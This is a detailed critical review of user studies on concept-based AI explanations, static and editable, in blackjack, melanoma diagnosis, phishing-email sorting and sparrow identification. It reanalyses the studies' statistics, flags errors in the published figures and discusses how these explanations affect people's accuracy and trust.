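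The paper also reports that editing increased agreement, from 77.1% on moves without edits to 86.7% on moves with them (p = .041), which Furby and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater trust. However, the 86.7% counts a match with any of the model's suggestions (52 of 60 moves). Players matched the original suggestion on only 46 of the 60, or 76.7%, almost the same as on moves without edits.

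Players agreed with the final suggestion on 50 of the 60 moves (83.3%). They could adjust the sliders until the model suggested the move they already wanted, so the rise in agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they came to trust the model more.

### Do static concepts work just as well?

Furby and colleagues base their claim about similar effects on two tests, neither of which found a statistically significant difference. One compared the 23 people who used the sliders with a pool that included label-only and static players (p = .27). The other compared the same 23 with people who had sliders but never used them (p = .195).

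But neither test compares static concepts with editable ones. The first mixes people who saw concepts with people who did not. The second compares people who chose to edit with people who did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much trouble they had deciding. With the weak model and no saliency maps, slider users chose the right move 84.3% of the time and non-users 75.7%. This is the largest such gap in the study, but we can't tell how much of it came from editing.

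The direct effect of editing on accuracy was probably small. Players edited concepts on 60 moves, and the model's suggestion changed on at most 29 of them. Even if every change had turned a wrong decision into a right one, accuracy across the editable groups would have risen by at most 4 percentage points. Editing could have had a larger effect only if players learned something from it that helped on other moves.

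The paper does not directly compare all players who had static concepts with all those who had editable ones, but its other figures allow an estimate. The average across all 104 players was 83.6%, and the label-only and static groups together averaged 83.8%, so the editable groups must have averaged about 83.4%. The table below combines the editable displays with and without saliency maps.

| Display | Accurate model | Weak model | Both models |
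|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only support | 84.6% | 78.1% | 81.4% |
| Static concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% | 86.2% |
| Editable concepts | about 84–85% | about 82–83% | about 83.4% |

Overall, people with editable concepts were almost 3 percentage points less accurate than people with static ones. Based on the standard errors in the paper, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 1. A 7-point loss would more than cancel the benefit of seeing the concepts, while a 1-point gain would make the sliders slightly useful. The data are compatible with both, so they do not show that the two displays have similar effects.

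To support that claim, the researchers would have needed an equivalence test. They would first decide how large a difference matters, say 2 points, and then show that the true difference is very likely smaller. This would take many more participants than the blackjack study had, which was 26 with static concepts and 52 with editable ones. Accuracy varied so much between players that even detecting a true difference of 3 points four times out of five would take roughly 150 people per display.

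Editable concepts did slightly better than static ones with the weak model, as we would expect if corrections help when the model makes mistakes, but 6 or 7 points worse with the accurate model. That gap is large enough to be worth testing properly, but it depends heavily on the 13 people in the best-performing static group.

Furby and colleagues suggest that interventions led people to trust the accurate model too much, but this is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy. The accurate model was right 98.9% of the time, so players would have done better by following its original suggestions more often. The edits themselves can't explain much of the gap either. Players edited the accurate model's concepts on 20 moves, and on 17 of them they still chose its original suggestion, which was right, so at most three mistakes came from those moves.

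Most of the difference must therefore come from moves where nobody edited anything. On those moves, people with sliders agreed with the accurate model 78.8% of the time, or 76.0% if they also had saliency maps, compared with 84.5% for people with static concepts. The longer list of concepts may have distracted players or given them more reasons to doubt good advice. The groups may also have differed by chance.

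### Errors in the published figures

Some of the paper's figures are wrong, and Furby and colleagues did not fix them in the published version. The accuracy table gives 84.6% for all players with the accurate model and 78.1% with the weak one. These figures and their standard errors are identical to the label-only ones, so the researchers probably copied the wrong rows. The averages for the separate groups imply that the correct figures are about 86% and 81%. Players still did better with the accurate model, but by about 5 points instead of 6.5.

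The table also appears to swap the average accuracies for people who used the sliders and everyone else. It lists 83.3% for slider users, which is too low because every subgroup of them averaged at least 83.4%. Swapping that figure with the 84.7% listed for everyone else makes both consistent with the overall average. The swap also fits the text, which describes slightly higher accuracy among slider users, while the table as printed shows them doing worse.

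The paper makes another mistake when it discusses trust. It compares how often players agreed with the models to the models' task accuracy, but the figures it gives, 99.8% and 96.4%, are for concept accuracy. Players agreed with the weak model 74.6% of the time, which is about 7 points below its true task accuracy of 81.3%, not 22 points below as the paper's figure suggests. Players were therefore much less sceptical of the weak model than the paper's comparison implies.

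Furby's thesis also breaks accuracy down by how skilled players said they were. With the accurate model, every skill level averages at least 89%, which cannot be right if the same players averaged about 86% overall. These problems don't change the averages for the individual groups, but they are a reason to be cautious about small differences between the groups.

### Noticing what the model gets wrong

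The clearest advantage of the editable displays was that they seemed to help people notice the weak model's flaw. In a survey after the games, participants could comment on the model in their own words. Furby counted how many described at least part of the problem, such as the model misreading aces. Seven of the 13 people with sliders did, as did 5 of the 13 with sliders and saliency maps, compared with 2 of the 13 with label-only support and 2 of the 13 with static concepts. Nobody identified the whole problem.

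Even a label alone was sometimes enough for a player to spot an error. One player who saw only a label noticed that the AI "seemed to always assume an ace was 1". A player with static concepts saw that the AI counted inconsistently but did not find the cause. Players with sliders were more likely to trace the errors to particular cards, although one found the sliders confusing and did not see the point of them.

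These numbers are small, and they count only people who chose to mention the problem. The difference may also have nothing to do with editing. The static display showed only three concepts, so it could have left out the one the model got wrong. A static display with the full list might have revealed the flaw just as well.

Noticing a flaw did not clearly lead to better play either. With the weak model, the editable groups were only about 1 point more accurate than the static group, even though far more of their members described the problem. Some players may have worked it out too late to benefit. Others said they stopped using the model after losing a game, so they would have missed its good advice as well as its bad advice. In larger experiments with emails and sparrows, Bogani and colleagues later found signs that wrong concepts can similarly lead people to reject correct labels, although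 being able to edit the concepts may reduce this.

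## Doctors diagnosing skin lesions

Dermatologists already diagnose skin lesions from visible features, many of which a concept model can also detect. They should therefore be better than most people at spotting a wrong concept, but they may gain less from seeing a correct one. The most informative experiments come from two research groups, one that gave dermatologists concepts they could only read and another that gave them concepts they could edit.

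### Static concepts for melanoma

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested static concepts with 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists. They had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles in magnified photographs. The model looked for characteristics from a fixed list, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of the lesion. It diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two characteristics of the disease.

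This rule is simple enough that a clinician who knows it can predict the effect of some mistakes without editing controls. For example, if the model found exactly two melanoma characteristics and one is clearly wrong, the diagnosis should have been a mole.

Each clinician diagnosed the same set of images three times, with at least two weeks between rounds. They first worked alone, then saw the model's diagnosis, and finally saw the diagnosis with the characteristics behind it. The last display also outlined where the model had found each characteristic and showed how strong the evidence was. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles. The confidence and trust ratings are averages calculated from the paper's figures.

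| | No support | Label only | Static concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | – | about 7.5 | about 7.8 |
| Trust in the model's diagnosis (1–10) | – | about 6.7 | about 7.0 |

Seeing the model's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy by about 6 points. Adding the concepts raised it by less than 1 point more, which was not statistically significant (p = .34). With the concepts, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. Everyone completed the rounds in the same order, so practice may have contributed to both gains. But practice would normally favour the last round, when clinicians saw the concepts, so it is unlikely to explain why the concepts added so little.

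The paper's title emphasises trust and confidence, which reportedly rose by 17.5% and 12.3%, but the average ratings rose by only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, or 3% to 4%. The researchers probably averaged the percentage changes for individual images, which gives extra weight to increases from low ratings. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes of +100% and -50% average to +25%, even though the average rating is the same.

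Clinicians also agreed with the model more often when they saw the concepts (p = .009). The increase was larger when the model was wrong, but that result was not statistically significant. The model was wrong on about 19% of the researchers' test images. If it was wrong equally often in the experiment, clinicians followed correct advice about 80% of the time with the label alone and 82% with the concepts. As in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the extra information seems to have made people more willing to accept advice in general without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

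Some of the concepts gave doctors little to check. The model's most common explanation for a mole was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma, which mostly restates the diagnosis. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had chosen this term for most of the moles, and many participants disagreed with it. When clinicians and the model both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the model somewhat more if the characteristics it gave matched the ones they had chosen in the first round. This was not true for moles, and Chanda and colleagues suspect "melanoma simulator" is part of the reason.

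In the first round, clinicians often chose different characteristics for the same image. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the average overlap between two clinicians' choices was only 0.28, almost the same as the overlap between clinicians and the model (0.27). The low overlap partly reflects different diagnoses, and clinicians may have listed only the features they considered most important. Even so, two dermatologists who could edit the model's concepts might often have made different corrections for the same image.

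### A second study with eye tracking

The same group found a clearer benefit in a later experiment. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, first with only the model's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with concept explanations as well. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = .013).

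The researchers suggest three reasons why concepts helped more this time. Participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, the model was more accurate, and the display showed only the concept the model was most confident about. The third reason would fit Das and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment, in which concept explanations helped only after that team shortened them. But the researchers changed all three things at once, so their study can't show which mattered.

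The two results may also differ by chance. The estimated gains were 0.9 and 2.8 points, and random variation could easily produce a gap of that size. Both studies are compatible with a true benefit of about 2 points.

Even that may be too high, because participants again saw the concepts second. Chanda and colleagues point out that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, which makes it less likely that participants remembered particular lesions. But they could still have become better at the task or more used to the model. A group that saw only the label both times would have shown how much people improve without concepts.

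Unlike the old model, the new one predicts the diagnosis through a separate output, which the researchers added so that they could also train the model on images without concept labels. The concepts on the screen no longer determine the diagnosis, so changing one would not affect it. The old model could support editable concepts, but the new one would need a redesign to do so, even though its display looks much the same to a doctor.

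With the label alone, eye tracking showed that dermatologists' eyes stopped an average of 14.2 times per image when they agreed with the model and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With concepts added, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Dermatologists seem to look harder when they disagree with the model, or when the case is difficult enough to cause disagreement.

There is little comparable evidence from other specialties. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and only six of those studies used concepts. In the largest of the six, 46 clinicians working with obstetric ultrasound judged explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases, which is encouraging but does not show that they made better decisions. In a study of prostate scans, seven radiologists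 scored the scans more accurately with interactive concept explanations. In another small study, with six clinicians, concept scores together with example images raised confidence in the model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

Interactive explanations may also save time, which accuracy figures don't measure. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* describes an interactive model for prostate scans that shortened non-experts' reading time by 58 seconds.

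### Doctors with editable concepts

Furby and colleagues gave editable concepts to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten photographs, five of melanoma and five of seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model detected 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and predicted whether the lesion was malignant. It was right on 88.5% of its test images but only seven of the ten in the study, so the doctors had three mistakes to find.

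All 12 doctors could change the concepts with sliders, and half also had saliency maps. Overall, they diagnosed 78.3% of the images correctly. They recognised 88.3% of the melanomas but mistook almost a third of the harmless growths for melanoma.

The doctors were more accurate than the model, but this does not show that the model helped them. The study had no comparison groups of doctors who worked alone, saw only the label, or saw concepts they could not edit, so the doctors might have done just as well without any help. They also reported giving little weight to the model's predictions. They worked from single photographs without a patient history, so they had less information than they usually would in a clinic.

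Doctors with saliency maps got 49 of 60 diagnoses right (81.7%), compared with 45 of 60 (75.0%) for those without. The reported p-value of .09 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about .18. The maps could plausibly have lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points or raised it by as much as 17.

Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders. They made 93 edits on 32 of the 120 images, a much larger share of decisions than the blackjack players edited. But two doctors made almost 60 of the edits, so the results reflect those two doctors' habits more than how doctors in general use sliders.

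| | Sliders only | Sliders and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 6 | 6 |
| Doctors who edited | 4 | 3 |
| Images edited | 27 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Total edits | 82 | 11 |
| Edits counted as corrections | 48 | 0 |
| Edits that changed the model's diagnosis | 12 | 2 |
| Doctors' accuracy | 75.0% | 81.7% |

Doctors with saliency maps seem to have used the sliders only to probe the model. They changed one concept on each of five images and left all five values close to those the model had detected. Furby and colleagues suggest that these doctors had already learned enough from the maps about how the model worked. If so, a better static display could give people some of what they learn from editing. But each group had only six doctors, so one or two who liked the sliders could have produced the whole difference between the groups.

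The doctors who edited made 55 correct diagnoses out of 70 (78.6%), and those who did not made 39 out of 50 (78.0%). One more mistake by the doctors who edited would have put them behind. The comparison has the same problem as the one between blackjack players who did and did not use their sliders, because the doctors chose whether to edit.

Doctors' edits generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the model's concepts, but the accuracy of its diagnoses mostly stayed the same or fell. Simulated corrections to a different skin model look much more promising. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), replacing 18 predicted concepts with the recorded true values raised the model's accuracy by 8.8 points, to 82.8%.

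Doctors changed far fewer concepts than that, an average of 2.5 per edited image, and only 14 of their 93 edits changed the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues explain this as they did the blackjack result: the model relied on different concepts from the people using it. If so, editing would have limited value even for experts, because a doctor could correct the feature that matters most to them with little effect on the model's output.

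### Does editing improve doctors' trust?

The study's most interesting claim is that editing helped doctors trust the model to the right degree. On images where they edited concepts, doctors chose the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, which is close to its accuracy of 70%. On the other images they chose it 81.8% of the time, which Furby and colleagues interpret as too much trust. The percentages correspond to these numbers of images:

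| | Chose the model's original diagnosis | Chose the other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor edited concepts | 21 | 11 |
| Doctor did not edit | 72 | 16 |

Doctors may instead have been more likely to investigate when the model disagreed with them. They edited 11 of the 27 images on which they disagreed with the model (41%), but only 21 of the 93 on which they agreed (23%). The table could look like this even if every doctor had settled on a diagnosis before touching a slider and never changed it, and editing had no effect on anyone's trust.

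The eye-tracking results make this explanation more believable, since dermatologists also looked harder at images when they disagreed with a model they could not edit. Difficult images could produce the same pattern by making doctors more likely both to disagree and to experiment. Editing may still have a real effect, but the comparison can't separate it from these alternatives. The pattern did not appear in blackjack, where players agreed with the original suggestion about equally often whether or not they edited.

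The statistical evidence is also weak. The reported p-value of .03 is one-tailed, and the test appears to treat all 120 diagnoses as independent, although they came from only 12 people. Two of those people made most of the edits, so if they were also sceptical of the model, they could account for much of the difference. The paper describes the result as a contrast between participants who edited and those who did not, but the figures compare images, and the seven doctors who edited contributed to both rows of the table.

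Even if editing did lower agreement to about 70%, doctors may still have trusted the model when it was wrong. A doctor who accepted all three of the model's wrong diagnoses and only four of its seven correct ones would agree with it 70% of the time. The 70% benchmark is also the model's accuracy across all ten images, and the model may have been right less often on the ones doctors chose to edit.

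A better test of trust is whether doctors accept correct diagnoses more often than wrong ones. Rough estimates from the study's totals suggest that they accepted the model's diagnosis about 90% of the time when it was right and about half the time when it was wrong, so they could often tell when to reject it. These estimates combine edited and unedited images, so they don't show whether the sliders helped.

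Furby and colleagues also report that doctors' agreement with the model on edited images rose to 78.1% after editing, which they take as a sign of greater trust. As in the blackjack study, this figure counts a doctor as agreeing if their diagnosis matched any the model displayed. Doctors agreed with the model's final diagnosis 65.6% of the time, the same rate as for its first.

### The missing comparison

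None of these skin studies compares static concepts with editable ones. The table shows the accuracy they measured at each level of support.

| Study | No support | Label only | Static concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, first study | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | – |
| Chanda and colleagues, eye-tracking study | – | 79.9% | 82.7% | – |
| Furby and colleagues | – | – | – | 78.3% |

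Accuracy is comparable only within a row, because the rows differ in their doctors, images and models, and Furby and colleagues also used a different diagnostic task. The last two rows therefore don't show that static concepts work better, nor do the first and last show that editable ones do.

A useful experiment would give the same doctors both displays, with identical concepts and advice, on different but equally difficult images. Half the doctors would start with each display, so that practice would not favour either one. The doctors would record a diagnosis after seeing the model's advice but before they could use the sliders. Researchers could then see whether a doctor already disagreed with the advice before editing, and whether editing changed the doctor's mind.

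Such a study would need about 80 doctors, far more than 12, each diagnosing 16 images with each display, to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. This estimate is based on how much dermatologists' scores varied between rounds in the eye-tracking study. Recruiting that many doctors is feasible, since both studies by Chanda and colleagues recruited about as many or more. Bogani and colleagues have compared static and editable concepts on a larger scale, but with emails and birds instead of patients.

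## Sorting legitimate from fraudulent email

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of static and editable concepts, in two experiments where a total of 705 people classified either emails or photographs of sparrows. In the email experiment, with 363 participants, editing had no measurable benefit. People with static concepts and people with editable ones both chose the right label 83% of the time.

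### The design of both experiments

Bogani and colleagues recruited native English speakers from the UK through Prolific, an online research platform. They randomly assigned people to one of the four levels of support. Each person had ten items, five from each class, and the model was wrong on one item in each class. The five most accurate people in each group earned a £5 bonus.

The two concept displays differed only in their controls, so this comparison is much cleaner than the one in the blackjack study. Both showed the model's label and six blue or grey concept boxes, three predictive of each class. Only the editable group could click the boxes and was asked to make them match their own judgment, so any difference between the groups reflects both the controls and that instruction.

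The researchers never told participants whether their answers were right, both to limit learning during the task and because people who use decision aids often can't check their answers straight away. As a result, people with editable concepts could not find out whether their edits improved their answers.

The researchers compared accuracy using mixed-effects logistic regression, which accounts for differences in people's ability and in the difficulty of items. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A ratio of 1 means that two groups did equally well. The researchers compared all six pairs of groups and applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, up to a maximum of 1.

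The researchers aimed for at least 85 people per group because simulations suggested that this would give them an 82% chance of detecting a small three-way interaction. In such an interaction, the benefit of each kind of support depends on whether the model is right, and that dependence differs between legitimate and fraudulent emails. The calculation does not show how small a difference between static and editable concepts the experiments could detect.

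### Accuracy with each kind of support

In the email experiment, participants read the subject line and body of each message and judged whether it was legitimate or fraudulent. Bogani and colleagues selected 30 emails from a dataset that Tóth, Bisztray and Dubniczky (2025) introduced in *Constructing and Benchmarking*. About half had been misclassified by at least one person in an earlier study. Three of the concepts pointed to fraud (problem alert, time pressure and attachment interaction) and three to a legitimate email (update notification, operational tone and reply request).

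The table shows how often each group was right. The two figures marked "about" are estimates based on the regression results.

| Support | People | Accuracy on all emails | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 89 | 76% | about 66% |
| Label-only support | 95 | 81% | 55% |
| Static concepts | 92 | 83% | 68% |
| Editable concepts | 87 | 83% | about 63% |

All three kinds of AI support improved accuracy over no support (p = .043 for labels only, p < .001 for static concepts and p = .002 for editable ones). Most of the gain came from the label. Adding static or editable concepts raised accuracy by only about 2 more percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

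The odds of a right answer were 1.06 times as high with static concepts as with editable ones (standard error 0.16, p = 1). The p-value is 1 only because it was corrected for multiple comparisons, so it doesn't show that the displays work equally well. Without the correction, it would be about .69. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.79 to 1.42, so either display could be better by 3 or 4 percentage points. With groups of this size, the corrected test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points. A large benefit from editing is therefore unlikely in this task, but a small one is still possible.

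### When the model was wrong

The one clear advantage of static concepts over label-only support was lower over-reliance. When the model's label was wrong, people with static concepts followed it 32% of the time, compared with 45% for people who saw only the label (p = .047). The next table gives the odds ratio for each pair of AI-supported groups, where a ratio above 1 favours the first display named.

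| Comparison | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Static concepts against label only | 0.95 (p = 1) | 1.99 (p = .047) |
| Editable concepts against label only | 1.01 (p = 1) | 1.49 (p = 1) |
| Static concepts against editable concepts | 0.94 (p = 1) | 1.34 (p = 1) |

Static concepts seem to have helped people tell good advice from bad. They made people more likely to reject wrong labels, with almost no change in how often they accepted right ones. In the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, the extra information instead made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice.

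When the model was wrong, people also did better with editable concepts than with labels alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. The difference between static and editable concepts was not significant either, with a confidence interval from about 0.8 to 2.2. These results therefore don't show that only static concepts protect people from bad advice.

Even the significant result is fragile. Each group made fewer than 200 decisions on emails that the model got wrong, covering at most six different emails. The regression accounts for differences in how hard the emails were, but not for differences in how much the concepts helped on each one. Much of the advantage could come from one or two emails where the boxes were obviously wrong.

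The benefit would also be smaller in practice, because the researchers deliberately included more of the model's mistakes than people would normally see. An improvement of 13 points on the fifth of the emails that the model got wrong adds 2.6 points to overall accuracy. On the full set of 1,000 test emails, the model was wrong 7.7% of the time, so the same improvement would add 1 point. Someone who accepted every label on that test set would be right 92.3% of the time, well above any group in the experiment, although the emails in the experiment were probably harder.

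A wrong label can also mislead professionals. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent that Microsoft developed to help security analysts check reported emails. Analysts who worked alone missed 17% of the malicious emails in one set. Those who saw the agent wrongly label the same kind of email as harmless, and could read a short rationale, missed 46%. No group saw the verdict without the rationale, so we can't tell whether the rationale did any harm. But Bono had swapped in generic rationales for a harmless verdict, chosen so that they didn't obviously conflict with each email, so analysts had few errors to notice. A wrongly coloured concept box is easier to notice and can warn people that the label may be wrong too.

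### How people edited

The 87 people with editable concepts made an average of 6.9 edits each, or about one for every nine concepts they saw, but 31 of them (36%) never edited anything. As a group, they changed only 22% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly, though this was more than the 9% they changed of those it had detected correctly (p < .001).

Most of the concepts they changed were probably right to begin with, because the model got most concepts right. Its error rates on the test set imply that it misjudged about one concept in ten. This share was probably higher in the experiment, where the emails were harder. But unless it was above about 29%, people changed more correct concepts than wrong ones. People would have made some of these changes to probe the model, which does no harm if they ignore or undo the result. Other changes may reflect disagreement about what the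 concept means.

People were right on 82% of the emails where they edited a concept and 83% of those where they did not (p = .248). As with the doctors in the skin lesion study, this comparison could hide a benefit, because people may edit more when an email is difficult. Among people who edited at least once, the odds of a right answer were about 1.2 times as high on emails with edits as on emails without them, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = .511).

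Excluding the people who never edited did not change the main result. The odds of a correct answer were then 0.86 times as high with static concepts as with editable ones (p = 1). This slight advantage for editing could easily be due to chance or to more careful people choosing to edit.

### Confidence and trust

The four groups were about equally confident in their answers (p = .588), so seeing or editing concepts did not make people noticeably surer. People gave the highest possible confidence rating for 25% of their answers and the lowest for 3%, and neither share differed significantly between groups.

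Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the three groups with AI support (p = .187), nor did any of the eight questionnaire items. After the researchers excluded people who never edited, one item did differ. Those who had edited agreed less that the system could do the task better than a novice human (median 3.5 on a seven-point scale, versus 4.0 for people who saw only labels; p = .007).

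Bogani and colleagues suggest that interacting with the concepts may have partly reduced people's trust in the model's abilities. However, people who edited concepts did not give significantly different ratings from people who saw static ones (p = .872). Any drop in trust may come from seeing the model's mistakes rather than from correcting them. A lower rating could also be appropriate, since the model was only slightly more accurate than unaided participants on these emails (80% against 76%).

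### Why editing may have added so little

One possible reason is that the task was too familiar. Most people have practice in judging suspicious emails, and someone who has already made up their mind has little reason to explore how the model would respond to different concepts. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) found similarly high confidence without AI support in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, where they briefly trained 30 people to recognise warning signs and then had them sort made-up workplace emails. Participants were right 82.1% of the time. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 when they were right and still 70 when they were wrong, and people this sure of their wrong answers may not think to check them.

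Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Unaided participants in Bogani and colleagues' experiment misjudged almost a quarter of the emails, so there was plenty of room to improve, and seeing the model's label did help.

The concepts were also subjective. When two of the researchers independently judged which concepts each email contained, they agreed only 74% of the time, so they typically disagreed about one or two of an email's six boxes. In one email from the experiment, a mailing list member asks whether anyone knows of a book about a boy who disappeared in 1972. The email clearly asks for a reply, but it is harder to decide whether it has an "operational tone", which the instructions defined as an informational, procedural, technical or organisational style.

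Better definitions might reduce such disagreements. Two coders who used the *Phishing Codebook* (2024) to describe phishing emails reached a kappa of 0.80 for urgency cues. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. This score is high, though the other features the paper lists scored between 0.94 and 0.96.

People can agree that a concept is present and still disagree about what it implies. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) analysed readers' comments on phishing emails written by AI. Of those that treated urgency or pressure as a good or bad sign, 52.4% were positive and 47.6% negative. One reader singled out an email for its professional appearance and sense of urgency, while another asked, "Why must this be urgent?" Bogani and colleagues told participants who saw concept displays that time pressure predicted fraud, but any who considered it a normal part of office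 life may not have been convinced.

The model's training labels were unreliable too. Tóth and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, label the emotions and intentions in every email. They chose it because its emotion labels came closest to those of two human experts on a sample of 100 emails, but it matched the experts' labels exactly on only 25% of the emails and closely on 42%. The concept model learned to reproduce Claude's labels, so a person who corrected a box to match expert opinion could easily contradict what the model had learned.

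Bogani and colleagues also renamed several concepts to make them clearer to participants. The table shows the original names, how many of the 1,000 test emails the dataset labels with each concept, and how often the model detected the concept in those emails.

| Concept shown to participants | Name in the dataset | Emails with the concept | Share the model detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alert | Fear or authority | 501 | 91% |
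| Time pressure | Urgency | 553 | 94% |
| Attachment interaction | Open attachment | 67 | 7% |
| Update notification | Curiosity | 262 | 50% |
| Operational tone | Neutral | 416 | 82% |
| Reply request | Reply | 33 | 24% |

The new names may have helped people understand the display, but some of them changed the meaning. The clearest case is "update notification", which participants read was information about activities or interests within an established service or relationship. The model had learned it from emails labelled as appealing to curiosity, so someone could apply the definition perfectly and still enter the wrong value for the concept the model had learned.

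The table also shows that the model was worst at detecting the concepts that people could check most easily. It missed 93% of the emails labelled as encouraging people to open an attachment and 76% of those labelled as asking for a reply. Anyone could correct these mistakes by reading the email, but the two concepts were rare, so people had few chances to do so. The model was much better at detecting problem alerts and time pressure, which were far more common.

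I'm not sure any of this mattered as much as a simpler problem, which is that correcting the concepts could hardly improve the model.

When the researchers gave the task predictor the recorded value of every concept, its accuracy on the test emails rose only from 92.3% to 93%, so misread concepts did not cause most of its wrong labels. A fraudulent email with a routine tone and no time pressure could be mislabeled even if every concept value were correct. Better training labels might raise the 93% figure, but with this model, even someone who corrected every concept perfectly would have fixed few of its mistakes. People could still have learned from probing, but the results show no sign that this made them more accurate.

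The researchers also removed information that people normally use to spot fraud, deleting sender addresses and replacing the names of people and companies with placeholders. They wanted to stop participants from ignoring the concepts and relying on cues the model did not have. In the emails that Winokur and colleagues created, 74% of the phishing messages came from an external sender, compared with 18% of the legitimate ones. This gap was larger than for any of the other five cues they recorded.

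Removing these cues should have made the concepts more useful, so it does not directly explain why editing failed to help. But it also removed much of what people could have added to the model's reading of the text. With a real inbox, someone might notice a suspicious address and reject the label without touching the concepts. An interface could instead include such evidence among its concepts. *PiMRef* (2025), for instance, defines a phishing email as one that both impersonates someone and calls on the reader to act. It is easier to determine whether a sender is genuine than whether an email has an operational tone, and a person who knows the real sender could correct the model with some authority.

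## Telling two sparrow species apart

In their second experiment, Bogani and colleagues asked 342 people to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Editing had a much better chance to help here than it did with the emails. The researchers expected the birds to be unfamiliar, but anyone can see whether a chest has stripes. People with editable concepts were right 83% of the time and people with static concepts 82%, so once again, offering the controls made no measurable difference. But people who used the controls did better than those who ignored them, which the researchers take as evidence that editing helps.

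### Visible concepts that the model often misread

The design was largely the same as in the email experiment, but participants first saw three example photographs of each species. The researchers used only photographs that clearly showed every relevant part of the bird. Two of the researchers independently judged which concepts were present and agreed 90% of the time, compared with 74% for the emails.

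The model was much worse than people at detecting these concepts. The table compares its detections on 59 test photographs with the dataset's labels. The percentages follow from the precision and recall the researchers report.

| Concept shown to participants | Name in the dataset | Species it points to | Detections that match the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | Buff nape | Le Conte's | 39% |
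| Warm-coloured chest | Buff breast | Le Conte's | 75% |
| Plain sides | Solid belly | Le Conte's | 71% |
| Crested head | Brown crown | Savannah | 49% |
| White throat | White throat | Savannah | 80% |
| Striped chest | Striped breast | Savannah | 56% |

Overall, the model matched the dataset on 62% of the concepts, while guessing would match about half. The two worst concepts are the ones whose meaning changed most when the researchers renamed them. The nape is the back of the neck, not the eyebrow, and a crown can be brown without having a crest. Some of the mismatches come from the dataset, which labels whole species rather than individual birds. The photographs in the experiment probably had fewer errors, since the researchers' own annotations showed at most two wrong concepts per bird where the model's label was right.

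Correcting the concepts could also fix the model's mistakes, which was hardly possible with the emails. The task predictor got 81.4% of the 59 test birds right using the model's own detections, and all of them when given the recorded value of every concept. The perfect score was inevitable because any one of the recorded values identifies the species. As in the bird test by Koh and colleagues, these values describe the species, and the researchers picked six concepts on which the two species differ.

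The same choice may have made editing less necessary. The six concepts always changed together in training, so the training data gave no basis for weighting one more heavily than another. Someone with a static display could therefore roughly estimate the corrected prediction by counting how many visible features matched each species.

### Accuracy with each kind of support

The table shows how often each group was right. The figures marked "about" are estimates from the overall accuracy and the regression results.

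| Support | People | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 85 | 73% | 74% | about 70% |
| Label-only support | 85 | 79% | 85% | about 54% |
| Static concepts | 86 | 82% | 90% | about 53% |
| Editable concepts | 86 | 83% | 89% | 60% |

Both groups with concepts did significantly better than people with no support (p = .016 for static concepts and p = .005 for editable ones), while the label-only group did not (p = .513). Neither concept group differed significantly from the label-only group (p = 1 for static and p = .637 for editable), so these results don't show that concepts help more than a label.

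Any real advantage over the label may also have little to do with the model's detections. The instructions for the two concept groups listed the six features and the species each one indicated, with pictures of where to look. The other two groups didn't get this information. For people who had never compared these sparrows, the list and pictures might have helped just as much without an AI system. A label-only group given the same list and pictures would have shown how much the detected concepts added.

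Static and editable concepts came with the same feature list, so comparing them avoids this problem. The odds of a right answer were 0.93 times as high with static concepts as with editable ones (standard error 0.20, p = 1, 95% confidence interval about 0.61 to 1.42). Editing could plausibly have lowered accuracy by as much as 4 percentage points or raised it by as much as 6, a less precise estimate than the email result. With these groups, the corrected test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points, so it could easily miss a benefit that would matter in practice.

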